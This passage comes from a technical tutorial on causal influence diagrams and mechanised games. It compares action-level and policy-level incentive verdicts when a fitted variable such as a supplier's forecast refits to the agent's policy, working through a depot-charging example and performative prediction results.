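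Pr(v | m) = ∏_V Pr(v | parents of V, m_V)

where ∏ is a product sign and m_V is the value of V's own mechanism variable.

A rationality relation is an assumption about how an agent picks its rule. For each combination of parameters and other agents' rules, it lists the rules the agent might choose. The list always has at least one entry and may have several, because an agent can be indifferent. Under the best-response relation, a rule π_D is on the list if it maximises the agent's expected utility while everyone else's rules, π_−D, stay fixed:

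π_D ∈ argmax_π̂ E_(π̂, π_−D)[U]

If each agent makes one decision and all play best responses, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule. Other relations can describe agents that use nearly optimal rules or act at random.

In this framework, arrows between mechanism variables can only lead into decision rules, so the parameters of chance nodes have no parents. The depot's arrow Π → Θ_F therefore cannot appear in a mechanised game as long as the forecast is a chance node. To include it, the analyst has to draw the forecaster as a second agent, whose decision is the forecast and whose utility is the forecast's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, allow arrows between any two mechanism variables.

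Even when the diagram includes the forecaster as an agent, the best-response relation uses rule replacement, in which the depot compares its rules while the forecaster's rule stays fixed. Evening charging earns 1 more than night charging whatever the forecast, so the only equilibrium has evening charging, an evening forecast and a payoff of 1. Yet do(Π_D = always night) earns 3, because the forecaster responds to the new rule. An analyst can therefore add every mechanism variable correctly, take the prediction from the equilibrium, and still conclude that the depot will charge in the evening.

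### Pre-policy and post-policy queries

The analyst answers a post-policy query by solving the game and then altering it, and a pre-policy query by altering the game before solving it, so that the agents can respond to the change. Hammond and colleagues show that post-policy interventions are interventions on ordinary variables, while pre-policy interventions are interventions on mechanism variables. They stress that the difference is what the agents know when they choose their rules, not who moves first in the game.

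Their main example adapts a model of the job market by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees only whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

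| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| never goes to university | hires everyone who didn't go, and graduates with any probability q | 5 |
| goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | hires every graduate, and others with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| always goes | hires every graduate, and others with a probability of at most 3/5 | 7/2 |

An ordinary prediction involves no intervention. If we observe a worker at university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody goes, and the worker's expected utility is either 4 or 7/2.

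For a post-policy query, someone forces the worker to go to university without the hiring system knowing. The average cost is now 3/2, since lazy workers have to go too. In the last two equilibria the system hires every graduate, so the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the first equilibrium no worker was going to university, so the system could hire graduates with any probability q at no loss to the firm. The worker then gets 5q − 3/2, which can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. The published answer lists only those two end points.

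The pre-policy query replaces the worker's rule with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. The firm knows about the lottery, so a degree no longer reveals anything about the worker. Hiring earns the firm (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 on average and rejecting earns it −1/2, so the system hires everyone. The worker gets 5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4 on average.

These two queries differ in both what the worker does and what the firm knows, so a fair comparison should have the worker always go to university in both. If the firm knows this rule in advance, it hires every graduate, and Hammond and colleagues report a utility of exactly 7/2. If the firm doesn't know, the utility ranges from −3/2 to 7/2. There is a similar gap with the lottery. If the firm doesn't know about it, the lottery is a case of rule replacement, and the worker's utility can be anywhere between 7/4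 and 17/4, depending on the equilibrium.

The hiring system has the same role here as the supplier's forecaster. Earlier work modeled a soft intervention on a variable as a hard intervention on its mechanism, so replacing the rule at D would be the same as setting Π_D. Hammond and colleagues consider the two interventions essentially equivalent for a single agent that remembers enough about its earlier decisions, but warn that their effects can differ greatly when there are several agents.

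### Interventions that only some agents see

Fox points out in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024) that the effect of a disruption to one firm in a supply chain depends on which other firms know about it and how they change their plans. Mishra and colleagues let each agent see some interventions and miss others. In their example, a worker has an outside job offer that the firm hasn't heard about, and the firm has a hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed to the worker.

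Any intervention on a causal game can provably be built from four operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an ordinary variable and removing one. "Fixing" here includes replacing one distribution with another. The analyst arranges the operations in stages and matches each agent to the stage whose version of the game it sees. At each stage, the analyst solves the current game, locks in the decision rules of the agents who will see no further changes, and applies the next set of operations.

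One application is commitment, where an agent gains by binding itself to a rule in advance. In the following game, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is (T, L), and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B privately, the follower stays with L and the leader gets 1. (The paper's text gives 2, but its payoff table gives 1.) The leader does best by publicly committing to play T with probability 2/3, which makes the follower just willing to play R and gives the leader about 3.67.

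The depot is in the same position as the leader, since a night rule pays only if the forecaster learns about it.

Mishra and colleagues also found that an intervention on an ordinary variable can remove arrows between mechanism variables. Normally, the firm's best hiring rule depends on the worker's rule, because that rule determines what a degree reveals about the worker. If a government sends everyone to university and the firm knows this, the firm's best rule no longer depends on the worker's, so the arrow between the two rules disappears. An analyst who adds an intervention to a mechanised diagram therefore has to work out the diagram's arrows again.

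### Testing for arrows

So far, the arrows between mechanism variables have come from the analyst's beliefs about who adapts to what. Kenton and colleagues propose experiments that would check them, in which the same situation repeats over many episodes. An object-level intervention changes a variable in a single episode after learning has converged, and a mechanism intervention changes how the variable works in every episode, so learners can adapt only to the second. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter observes many episodes after everything has settled. (Strictly, it would take infinitely many.)

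Leave-one-out discovery tests one possible arrow at a time. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable other than V, including the mechanism variables, and then changes W alone. If V's distribution changes under at least one setting of the other variables, the arrow exists. With everything else fixed, W can't affect V indirectly, so the procedure works even when mechanism variables influence each other in a loop.

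The depot has three ordinary variables (charging, forecast and payoff) and three mechanism variables. That makes 30 possible arrows, but three experiments settle how to draw the forecast:

1. Override the charging on one day. The noon forecast stays the same, so there is no arrow D → F.
2. Install the night rule for a year, but stop the supplier from refitting. The forecast still stays the same, so there is no arrow Π → F.
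3. Install the night rule for a year and let the supplier refit. The forecaster changes, so there is an arrow Π → Θ_F.

The third experiment applies the test for a fitted variable. It is also the hardest to run, because it needs a year of real operation or a simulation that includes the supplier. Kenton and colleagues expect automatic discovery to be most useful in software, where experiments are easy to run. They also recommend checking a diagram with thought experiments, though these are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of how the supplier works.

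### Telling decisions from other variables

A variable's mechanism may adapt without the variable being a decision. Kenton and colleagues look for variables that adapt because of their effects on something else. They call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions:

- It remains when W no longer affects any other ordinary variable, which indicates that W matters for its own sake.
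- It disappears when V no longer affects any other ordinary variable, which indicates that V was adapting for the sake of its effects.

To cut off a variable's effects, the experimenter makes the variables that directly depend on it ignore their parents. This applies in every episode, so that the learner can discover the change. V is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and W is a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. In the mouse example, position isn't a utility, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

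In the depot example, a supplier that refits on a schedule would keep doing so even if the forecast stopped affecting the tariff. The arrow Π → Θ_F therefore fails the second condition, and the forecast becomes a chance node. The procedure's last step keeps only the arrows between ordinary variables, so the forecast appears frozen in the finished influence diagram, even though the experiments showed that it isn't.

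The analyst can avoid this by adding a node for the forecast's accuracy. If the supplier scored accuracy differently, the result would be a different forecaster, and if the score no longer depended on the forecast, the forecaster would have no reason to adapt. The arrow from accuracy to the forecaster is therefore terminal, and the diagram should show the forecast as a second agent's decision.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They suggest mechanised diagrams might support a more general method but leave this to future work.

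They prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent.
2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation it could face, after any set of mechanism interventions.
3. Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order.
4. Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
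5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents, and agents can respond to the change.

The second and third assumptions are hard for learned systems to meet. The experimenter will miss an arrow if retraining gets stuck on the old policy, and will see an arrow that isn't there if retraining lands on a different but equally good policy. Weaker conditions are enough to find a decision node, but the procedure may then label other variables as decisions too.

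### The training process as the agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Whether something qualifies can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

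The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, and the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't, though a deployed model that can read about a change and act on it could be an exception. People count as agents on their own, since telling them what has changed is usually enough for them to adapt.

The experiment has to include retraining, even if the analyst only cares about the controller it produces. If the engineer changes how the tariff works and watches the deployed controller without retraining it, the charging rule will stay the same, so the engineer will find no arrow into the rule and therefore no agent.

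### Common drawing errors

*Agent Incentives* redesigns a recommender so that it is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that paper, point out that its diagram doesn't specify where the predictions come from. If designers fit the click model to past user data, the diagram is missing an arrow to the click model from the mechanism by which posts shift people's opinions. An experimenter can expose the error by changing how users react to posts in every episode, refitting the click model and retraining the recommender. If the recommender's policy changes, its behaviour depends on how it influences users. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence, although the published diagram shows no control incentive.

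Another error is to draw an agent as part of the environment. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and an actor uses these estimates to choose actions. The system as a whole clearly acts to influence both the state of the world and the reward. Treating the critic as the only agent seems reasonable, but the resulting diagram misses this influence. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the action taken. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so neither has a control incentive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

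An experimenter can reveal the mistake by changing how the actor's choices translate into its own score. The actor's rule changes in response, which means its action is a decision. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definition of a control incentive doesn't apply to it. A coarser diagram with fewer variables and a single agent is also accurate, and in that diagram the state and the reward have control incentives.

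Analysts can also go wrong by drawing a policy as if it were an ordinary variable. Langlois and Everitt did this in a 2021 study of agents whose actions a human can override. Their diagram has an arrow from the override to the policy, which a reader could take to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues make each action a decision and move the arrow to the mechanism variables. An experiment can distinguish the two readings. If the agent observes the override, changing it in a single episode could change the agent's choice in that episode. If it doesn't, only a lasting change in how the human overrides actions affects the agent's choices, because training then produces a different policy.

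The discovery procedure fails when an agent's rule affects its utility only through another agent. In one example, agent A's choice affects only B's utility, and B's choice affects A's. No path leads from A's decision to A's utility, so the procedure labels both as chance nodes. But A's rule influences B's rule, which affects A's utility. The same would happen with the depot if early charging had no value, because its charging time would then matter only through the supplier's refitting. A sign of this failure is that do(Π_A = π') changes A's payoff but do(A = a) never does. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't exploit this indirect influence, and leave open which learning systems do.

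The procedure also gives a wrong result when a robot assists a human and shares the human's utility. It finds the right arrows between mechanisms but treats the human and the robot as a single agent, because its labelling step doesn't separate agents with a common goal.

Finally, a node's label can depend on which other variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes it the utility. They find each labeling reasonable for its choice of variables, so a changed label isn't necessarily a mistake, but two analysts should compare their lists of variables before they argue about incentives.

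They advise including whatever the agent might use to exert influence and whatever might be valuable in itself. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. "The supplier's attitude towards the depot" would be a poor node because it is unclear what setting it would involve. "The forecaster fitted to the last 30 days of logs" is much better because an engineer could inspect it, replace it or stop the supplier from updating it.

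## Computing both verdicts and finding where they diverge

Once the diagram's arrows are settled, the analyst can compute the verdicts. One calculation is often enough, because action-level and policy-level comparisons give the same verdict when the agent's decision is the only variable that depends directly on its policy. There are a few exceptions, and fitted variables are by far the most important.

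### When the verdicts must agree

Let c be a context, meaning everything the agent observes before it acts, and let Q(c, d) be the expected utility of taking action d in that context, E[U | do(D = d), c]. As before, the expected utility of a policy π is an average of these action-level results:

J(π) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_d π(d | c) Q(c, d)

Suppose that no variable except D takes the policy as an input. P(c) is then the same for every policy, because the context arises before the agent acts. Q(c, d) is also the same, because everything that happens afterwards depends on the policy only through the action d. Now change the rule in one context c, so that the agent takes d' there instead of d, and leave the rest of the rule alone. Every other term in the sum cancels:

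J(π') − J(π) = P(c) × [Q(c, d') − Q(c, d)]

The left side compares two policies, and the bracket compares two actions. P(c) is positive for any context that can occur, so both comparisons have the same sign. If the new rule differs in several contexts, their contributions are summed. The analyst can therefore find the best policy by picking the best action in each context.

The mouse on the ice gains 0.05 from seeing the cheese because the cheese is on the left with probability 0.1, and going left in that context raises the mouse's chance of reaching it by 0.5.

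Agents that act many times need a longer formula, because changing one action also changes which situations arise later. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, states the standard formula, known as the performance difference lemma. It applies to a Markov decision process M in which each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the reward one step earlier:

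V_M(π') − V_M(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π'(s) Σ_a [π'(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q^π(s, a)

V_M(π) is the expected total reward under π, and d^π'(s) is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state s. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a once in state s and following the old policy afterwards, so it is an action-level quantity. If the new policy differs from the old one in only one state, the sum has only one term, and the signs agree again as long as the new policy visits that state.

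The lemma uses the same M for both policies, so it assumes rewards and transitions don't depend on which policy is in place. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* checks this assumption in a model of a shop's inventory. For a given stock level and order, expected profit is the same whether somebody forces that order on one day or installs a whole ordering policy.

An analyst also has to estimate action-level differences from interventions rather than from raw records. The same paper describes a clinic where treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of patients and treatment 1 would cure, say, the youngest 30%. The physicians give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth, none of whom recover, and give treatment 1 to everyone else. The recorded recovery rates are therefore 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1, whereas assigning treatments at random would give 40% and 30%. An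 analyst who used the recorded rates as values of Q would rank the treatments backwards and carry that mistake into the policy-level verdict.

### Where the agreement fails

With a fitted variable, P(c) or Q(c, d) can change with the policy, so the other terms in the sum no longer cancel. If the agent observes the fitted variable, as a recommender does when it reads a user profile, a new policy changes how often each context arises. If the fitted variable affects the payoff but the agent doesn't see it before acting, as with the depot's forecast, a new policy changes what each action is worth.

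Contexts of probability zero cause a smaller problem. Suppose the depot's controller has a rule for a blackout warning that the grid operator never issues. If the warning came, charging at once might be much better than waiting, and the action-level comparison would then clearly rank charging higher. But P(c) is zero, so every rule for that context has the same expected utility, and a search for the best policy could return any of them. Carey and colleagues therefore define control incentives only over contexts with positive probability. Hammond and colleagues guard against poor choices in zero-probability contexts by including a clause about them in their definition of when one decision rule matters to another.

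When an agent acts repeatedly, its policy helps determine which contexts have probability zero. Imagine a mouse that can eat a crumb worth 1, which ends the episode, or walk into a second room with two levers. The left lever does nothing and the right one releases cheese worth 10. The mouse's current policy is to eat the crumb, and to press the left lever if it is ever in the second room. If the mouse enters the room but still presses the left lever, it loses 1 relative to its current policy. Switching only to the right lever makes no difference because the mouse never enters the room, but making both changes gains 9.

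The performance difference lemma gives the correct total, −1 + 10, because it weights each state by how often the new policy visits it. If the analyst used the old policy's visits instead, the lever room would get no weight and no change would look worthwhile. Mandal calls a policy locally stable if it passes this weaker test, and globally stable if no replacement would earn more in the environment that the current policy has produced. Mandal also constructs a chain of states where exact local stability is achievable but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

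The two verdicts can also diverge when one rule governs several decisions that the agent can't tell apart. A new rule changes all of those decisions, while an action-level intervention changes only one.

### Separating the direct effect from refitting

To handle a fitted variable, write expected utility as a function of two things:

J(π) = F(π, m(π))

F(π, m) is the expected utility of rule π when the fitted variable is frozen at m, and m(π) is the variable's value after refitting to π. Rule replacement changes only the first input of F, while a policy-level intervention changes both.

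Research on performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later face, splits the loss in the same way. *Performative Prediction* (2020) writes DPR(θ, θ') for the expected loss of model θ' on the data that results from deploying model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after each candidate has produced its own data:

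- θ_PS is stable if θ_PS = argmin_θ DPR(θ_PS, θ)
- θ_PO is optimal if θ_PO = argmin_θ DPR(θ, θ)

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies both ideas to policies. Its stability test puts a rival policy in the environment that the current policy produced, where the rival "does not receive its own performative effect". This is rule replacement, so a policy is stable if no rule replacement can improve it. If the data distribution is the same for every model, the stable and optimal models coincide, which is the agreement condition again.

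If a single number p describes the policy and m changes smoothly with it, the slope of J has two parts:

dJ/dp = ∂F/∂p + (∂F/∂m) × (dm/dp)

The direct term, ∂F/∂p, is the effect of changing the rule with the fitted variable held fixed. The refitting term is the effect of the fitted variable on the agent's utility, multiplied by the amount the policy changes that variable. This term is zero if nobody refits or if the agent's utility doesn't depend on the fitted variable. The action-level and policy-level slopes have opposite signs only when the refitting term opposes the direct term and is larger in magnitude.

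Theorems that assume a fixed environment, such as the policy gradient theorem, omit the refitting term. Many learning algorithms use the policy gradient theorem to improve a policy step by step. Its proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the reward and transition terms not containing the policy's parameters. The resulting gradient accounts for how the agent's actions lead it into different states, but it has no term for a supplier who changes the tariff because the policy changed.

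For a switch between two policies, subtraction replaces the derivative:

J(π') − J(π) = [F(π', m(π)) − F(π, m(π))] + [F(π', m(π')) − F(π', m(π))]

The first bracket is the effect of the new rule before any refitting, and the second is the effect of the refitting. An analyst could also imagine refitting before the rule changes. The total would be the same, but the two parts might differ if the value of an action depends on the fitted variable.

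### A worked forecast example

The following example is constructed. It keeps the depot's payoffs but lets the tariff vary smoothly. Let A be 1 if the depot charges in the evening and 0 if it charges at night, and let p be the policy's probability of A = 1. The supplier's forecast M is the probability of evening charging that it has learned from the logs, so M = p after refitting. The tariff rises in proportion to the forecast:

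U = A + 3(1 − M)

An action-level intervention holds M fixed. Evening charging earns 1 + 3(1 − M) and night charging earns 3(1 − M), so evening charging is better by 1 whatever the forecast. Choosing the better action every day gives p = 1. The supplier then refits, M becomes 1, and the depot earns 1.

At the policy level, M = p, which gives

J(p) = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

The best policy is p = 0, which earns 3. The direct term is +1 and the refitting term is −3, so each additional percentage point of evening charging raises the depot's earnings by 0.01 at first but lowers them by 0.02 overall after the supplier has refitted.

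A grid of F values shows both comparisons. Each row is a rule, and each column is the policy the supplier last fitted the forecaster to.

| Rule in use | Forecaster fitted to "always evening" (M = 1) | Forecaster fitted to "always night" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always evening | 1 | 4 |
| Always night | 0 | 3 |

The action-level verdict comes from comparing entries within a column, and evening charging earns 1 more than night charging in both columns. The policy-level verdict comes from comparing the diagonal entries, where each rule is paired with the forecaster fitted to it, and there night charging earns 3 and evening charging earns 1. The depot can earn 4 only while it charges in the evening and the supplier still expects it to charge at night.

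"Always evening" is the only stable policy in this example, and it earns a third as much as the optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the fixed points of repeatedly retraining a prediction model can be far from optimal. "Always night" is optimal but not stable, since an engineer can gain 1 by overriding it for one evening. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) plots a similar case, in which the optimal model doesn't have the lowest loss on the data it produces. The same pattern appears in Newcomb's problem. An auditor who tested the night-charging controller one action at a time would wrongly conclude that it was making a mistake every day.

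#### Verdicts on the forecast

As in the original depot, the control incentive is absent if the decision node is today's charging and present (3 against 0) if the decision node is the policy.

For the value of control, suppose the depot could also set the forecast. It would choose M = 0, charge in the evening and earn 4. The gain depends on what it could earn otherwise:

- If M is frozen at 1, the best the depot can do is 1, so control is worth 3.
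- If M is frozen at 0, the depot already gets 4 by charging in the evening, so control is worth nothing.
- If the supplier refits M to each policy, the best the depot can do is 3, so control is worth 1.

In general, the frozen calculation gives 3M. One analyst studying a depot before a refit and another studying it afterward could report 3 and 0, even though the payoffs and the supplier's methods hadn't changed. A frozen value of control is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the policy the supplier had fitted the forecaster to.

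### When the agent observes the fitted variable

Response incentives need a different constructed example, because the agent has to observe the variable. Suppose an app shows each user one of two topics, A = 0 or A = 1. It first reads the user's profile X, which the operator has fitted to the topic that the past policy showed that user most often. The app earns 1 if A = X and 0 otherwise. Half the profiles are currently 0 and half are 1.

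With the profiles frozen, the only optimal policy is to copy the profile, which earns 1 every time. Setting a user's profile to the other value changes what the app shows, so X has a response incentive. It also has value of information, because without the profile the app could do no better than 1/2. The result requires both values to occur. If every profile were 1, always showing topic 1 would be optimal without reading the profile, and the response incentive would disappear.

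If the decision node is the policy, X is downstream of it, because the operator fits the profiles to the policy. A response incentive on X would require a path from X back to the decision, but that would create a loop, which the diagram can't contain. Value of information also doesn't apply to X, for the same reason.

The payoffs change too. "Always show topic 0" earns 1/2 with the old profiles, but after refitting, every profile is 0 and the policy earns 1, as much as copying did. The app can reach the highest payoff without reading any profiles because its own behaviour makes them uniform. If the app copies profiles, it still treats users differently according to their profiles, and an auditor interested in that behaviour needs the diagram with X frozen.

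This example has several stable policies. When all profiles are at 0, the best action is to show topic 0, and when all are at 1, it is to show topic 1. The app's best action depends on its history, unlike the depot's, so even an action-level analysis must specify which policy the operator fitted the profiles to.

### How strong the refitting has to be

Real forecasters rarely track a policy perfectly. The supplier might have little data on the depot, or might pool it with data from other customers. To represent this, let α between 0 and 1 measure how closely the forecast follows the policy:

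M = αp + (1 − α)/2

At α = 0 the forecast is always 1/2, and at α = 1 it is p, as before. Substituting this into the depot's payoff gives

J(p) = 3(1 + α)/2 + (1 − 3α)p

The direct term is still 1, but the refitting term is now −3α, so they cancel at α = 1/3. The best policy is to always charge in the evening when α is below 1/3 and to always charge at night when it is above.

| α | Always evening | Always night | Best policy |
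|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.50 | evening |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 1.80 | evening |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | any |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | night |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | night |

The action-level choice is the same in every row, because evening charging is always better by 1 on the day. An experiment that randomised single days would give this result at every α, so the analyst couldn't use it to determine which side of the threshold the depot was on.

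With the policy as the decision node, there is a control incentive on the forecast for every α above 0, because replacing the forecast with the one from the opposite policy changes the payoff by 3α. At α = 0.2, which is below the threshold, the incentive is present but the best policy is the same as it would be without refitting. A verdict of "present" therefore means that influence over the forecast affects the payoff. To learn whether that influence also changes what the agent does, the analyst has to compare the size of its effect with the direct effect.

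The value of control cannot replace that comparison. When the forecaster is refitted to each policy, the value of control rises from 1.5 at α = 0 to 2 at the threshold, then falls to 1 at α = 1. It peaks at the threshold because the two effects cancel there, so the payoff from the depot's best policy is lowest.

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) cites an earlier result that, when the performative effect is small enough, stable and optimal models are so close that designers don't need to model the effect explicitly. In the depot example, the payoffs do stay close near the threshold, and at α = 0.35 the stable policy earns only 0.05 less than the optimal one. But the policies are at opposite extremes, because J is linear in p and its maximum jumps from one end to the other. This difference matters for predicting when the vans will charge, even if a company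 concerned only with its electricity bill could ignore it.

### Thresholds and randomised policies

The derivative works well here because the forecast changes smoothly. Suppose instead that the supplier forecasts only a category, setting M = 1 if the depot charges in the evening on more than half of days and M = 0 otherwise. Then J(p) = p when p is above 1/2, and J(p) = 3 + p when it is 1/2 or less.

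At p = 1 ("always evening"), a small reduction in evening charging doesn't change the forecast, so the refitting term is zero. The slope is +1, so the reduction would lower earnings. But "always night" would earn 3 instead of 1, and p = 1/2 would earn 3.5. An analyst who tested only small changes would miss both improvements.

Mandal points out that earlier convergence results for performative reinforcement learning assume that the environment changes gradually with the policy. That assumption is hard to verify, and it can fail when other agents choose best responses, which can switch abruptly. Some difficulty remains even when the changes are smooth. Miller and colleagues note that a convex loss function, which normally rules out false optima, may no longer be convex once the model's own effect is included. An analyst should therefore compare policies that are far apart as well as neighbouring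 ones.

The best policy in this version is randomised. Randomising a single decision never helps when everything else is held fixed, but it can help once somebody refits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar case in which always playing action b is stable, but a policy that plays action a with probability 1/4 earns more reward.

In a fixed environment, an agent can combine two policies so that the share of time it spends in each state is a weighted average of the two original shares. This no longer holds when the transition probabilities depend on the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an error term for the resulting discrepancy and notes that the term is zero when the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy.

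It also matters at which level the agent randomises. Mandal considers mixtures in which the agent draws a policy at random for each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn. If the depot tossed a coin to choose between "always evening" and "always night", and the supplier refitted its forecaster to whichever rule came up, the depot would average (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If it tossed the coin every day, the supplier would see evening charging about half the time. At exactly half, the depot would earn 3.5. (A cautious operator would choose slightly less than half, since a short run of extra evenings could tip the forecast.)

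### Finding a flip in practice

The table lists the verdicts for the constructed examples. "Frozen" means the decision node is a single action and the fitted variable does not change. "Refitted" means the decision node is the policy.

| Question | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice when M = p | evening charging, which earns 1 after the supplier refits | night charging, which earns 3 |
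| Control incentive on the forecast | absent | present (3 against 0) |
| Value of control over the forecast | 3 if M is frozen at 1, 0 if frozen at 0 | 1 |
| Best choice when M = αp + (1 − α)/2 | evening for every α | evening below α = 1/3, night above it |
| Control incentive on the weaker forecast | absent | present for every α above 0 |
| Response incentive on the profile | present if both profile values occur | impossible |
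| Value of information for the profile | 1/2 | not defined, because the profile is downstream |

An analyst can look for similar flips in another system by the following steps:

1. List every variable outside the agent whose value or probabilities depend on the policy by a route other than the current action. If there are none, and the agent can set its rule separately in each context, compare actions in every context with positive probability and stop there.
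2. Choose a few rival policies. Include some that differ greatly from the current one, and at least one that randomises.
3. Fill in the grid of F, with a row for each rule and a column for each policy to which the variables could be fitted. The diagonal entries require complete refitting, and the others require running a rule while refitting is switched off.
4. Compare the entries within each column. If different columns have different winners, the action-level verdict depends on the system's history, so report the column along with the verdict.
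5. Compare the diagonal entries. If the winner differs from the winner in the current policy's column, the verdicts diverge.
6. Split the difference between the two winning policies into its direct and refitting effects, then weaken the refitting in the model until the ranking changes. This gives the threshold.
7. Measure how strongly the real system refits. Suppose the depot raises its evening charging from 50% to 100% of days, and the supplier's forecast rises from 50% to 60% after refitting. Then α is 0.2, which is below 1/3, and evening charging is still the better policy.

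## Which intervention a learning algorithm responds to

An incentive verdict predicts a trained agent's behavior only if training compares the same alternatives that the verdict is based on. In the depot with the smoothly varying tariff, raising the probability of evening charging has a direct effect of +1 on the payoff, and a total effect of −2 once the supplier has refitted its forecaster. The learning algorithm receives rewards rather than either of these numbers, and its update rule and the timing of the refits determine which of the two slopes it follows.

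### Two slopes from one depot

Suppose engineers train the controller with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. The controller runs for a batch of days. REINFORCE multiplies each day's reward by the rate at which the log-probability of that day's action changes with the policy's parameter, and moves the parameter in proportion to the average. If the parameter is p, the probability of evening charging, the rate is 1/p after an evening charge and −1/(1 − p) after a night charge. With the forecast at M, the expected update is proportional to

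p × (1/p) × [1 + 3(1 − M)] − (1 − p) × [1/(1 − p)] × 3(1 − M) = 1

The forecast cancels out, so the algorithm shifts probability towards the evening whatever the supplier predicts.

Even if the supplier refits after every update, so that M always equals p, evening charging still earns 1 more because all the days in one batch share the same forecast. The engineers would see average earnings fall from 2 to 1 as p rose from 0.5 to 1, although every update favoured the action that had earned more.

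A black-box search runs whole policies, adds up what each one earns, and keeps the better ones. Suppose it tries p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, and waits for the supplier to refit each time. The two policies earn 2.2 and 1.8, so the slope is (1.8 − 2.2)/0.2 = −2, and the search moves towards night charging. If the forecast instead stays at 0.5 during both trials, the policies earn 1.9 and 2.1, and the slope is +1. If the supplier doesn't refit between candidates, the search misses the effect of refitting, just as REINFORCE does.

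A lag can be worse than no refitting. If the search alternates between the two policies and the supplier is always one trial behind, p = 0.6 runs under the forecast fitted to p = 0.4, and p = 0.4 runs under the forecast fitted to p = 0.6. They then earn 2.4 and 1.6 respectively, for a slope of +4, because each policy's payoff reflects the forecast that the other policy produced.

| Training method | Forecaster during the comparison | Slope in p | Policy it moves towards | Payoff there after refitting |
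|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | the same for every action in a batch | +1 | always evening | 1 |
| Black-box search | frozen | +1 | always evening | 1 |
| Black-box search | refitted to each candidate | −2 | always night | 3 |
| Black-box search | one trial behind | +4 | always evening | 1 |

Designers could correct the policy gradient by adding the missing term, −3, but they would need to know how the forecast responds to p. They could also have the algorithm sample whole policies and score each one after a refit, which would make it a kind of black-box search.

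### When something modifies the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared learning algorithms in a related setting, where the policy affects which actions the agent ends up executing. They start from a Markov decision process, with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ, and add an action selection function:

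P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent executes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), but in a modified-action Markov decision process, the distribution of executed actions can be any function of the state and the whole policy π. The modification in one state can therefore depend on what the policy would do in a different state. A worn motor may turn some of a robot's intended movements into others, or engineers may introduce errors when they compress a network to fit small hardware. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

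Three standard objectives for reinforcement learning all lead to the same policies in an ordinary Markov decision process. One of them generalises to modified actions in two ways, so there are four objectives to compare.

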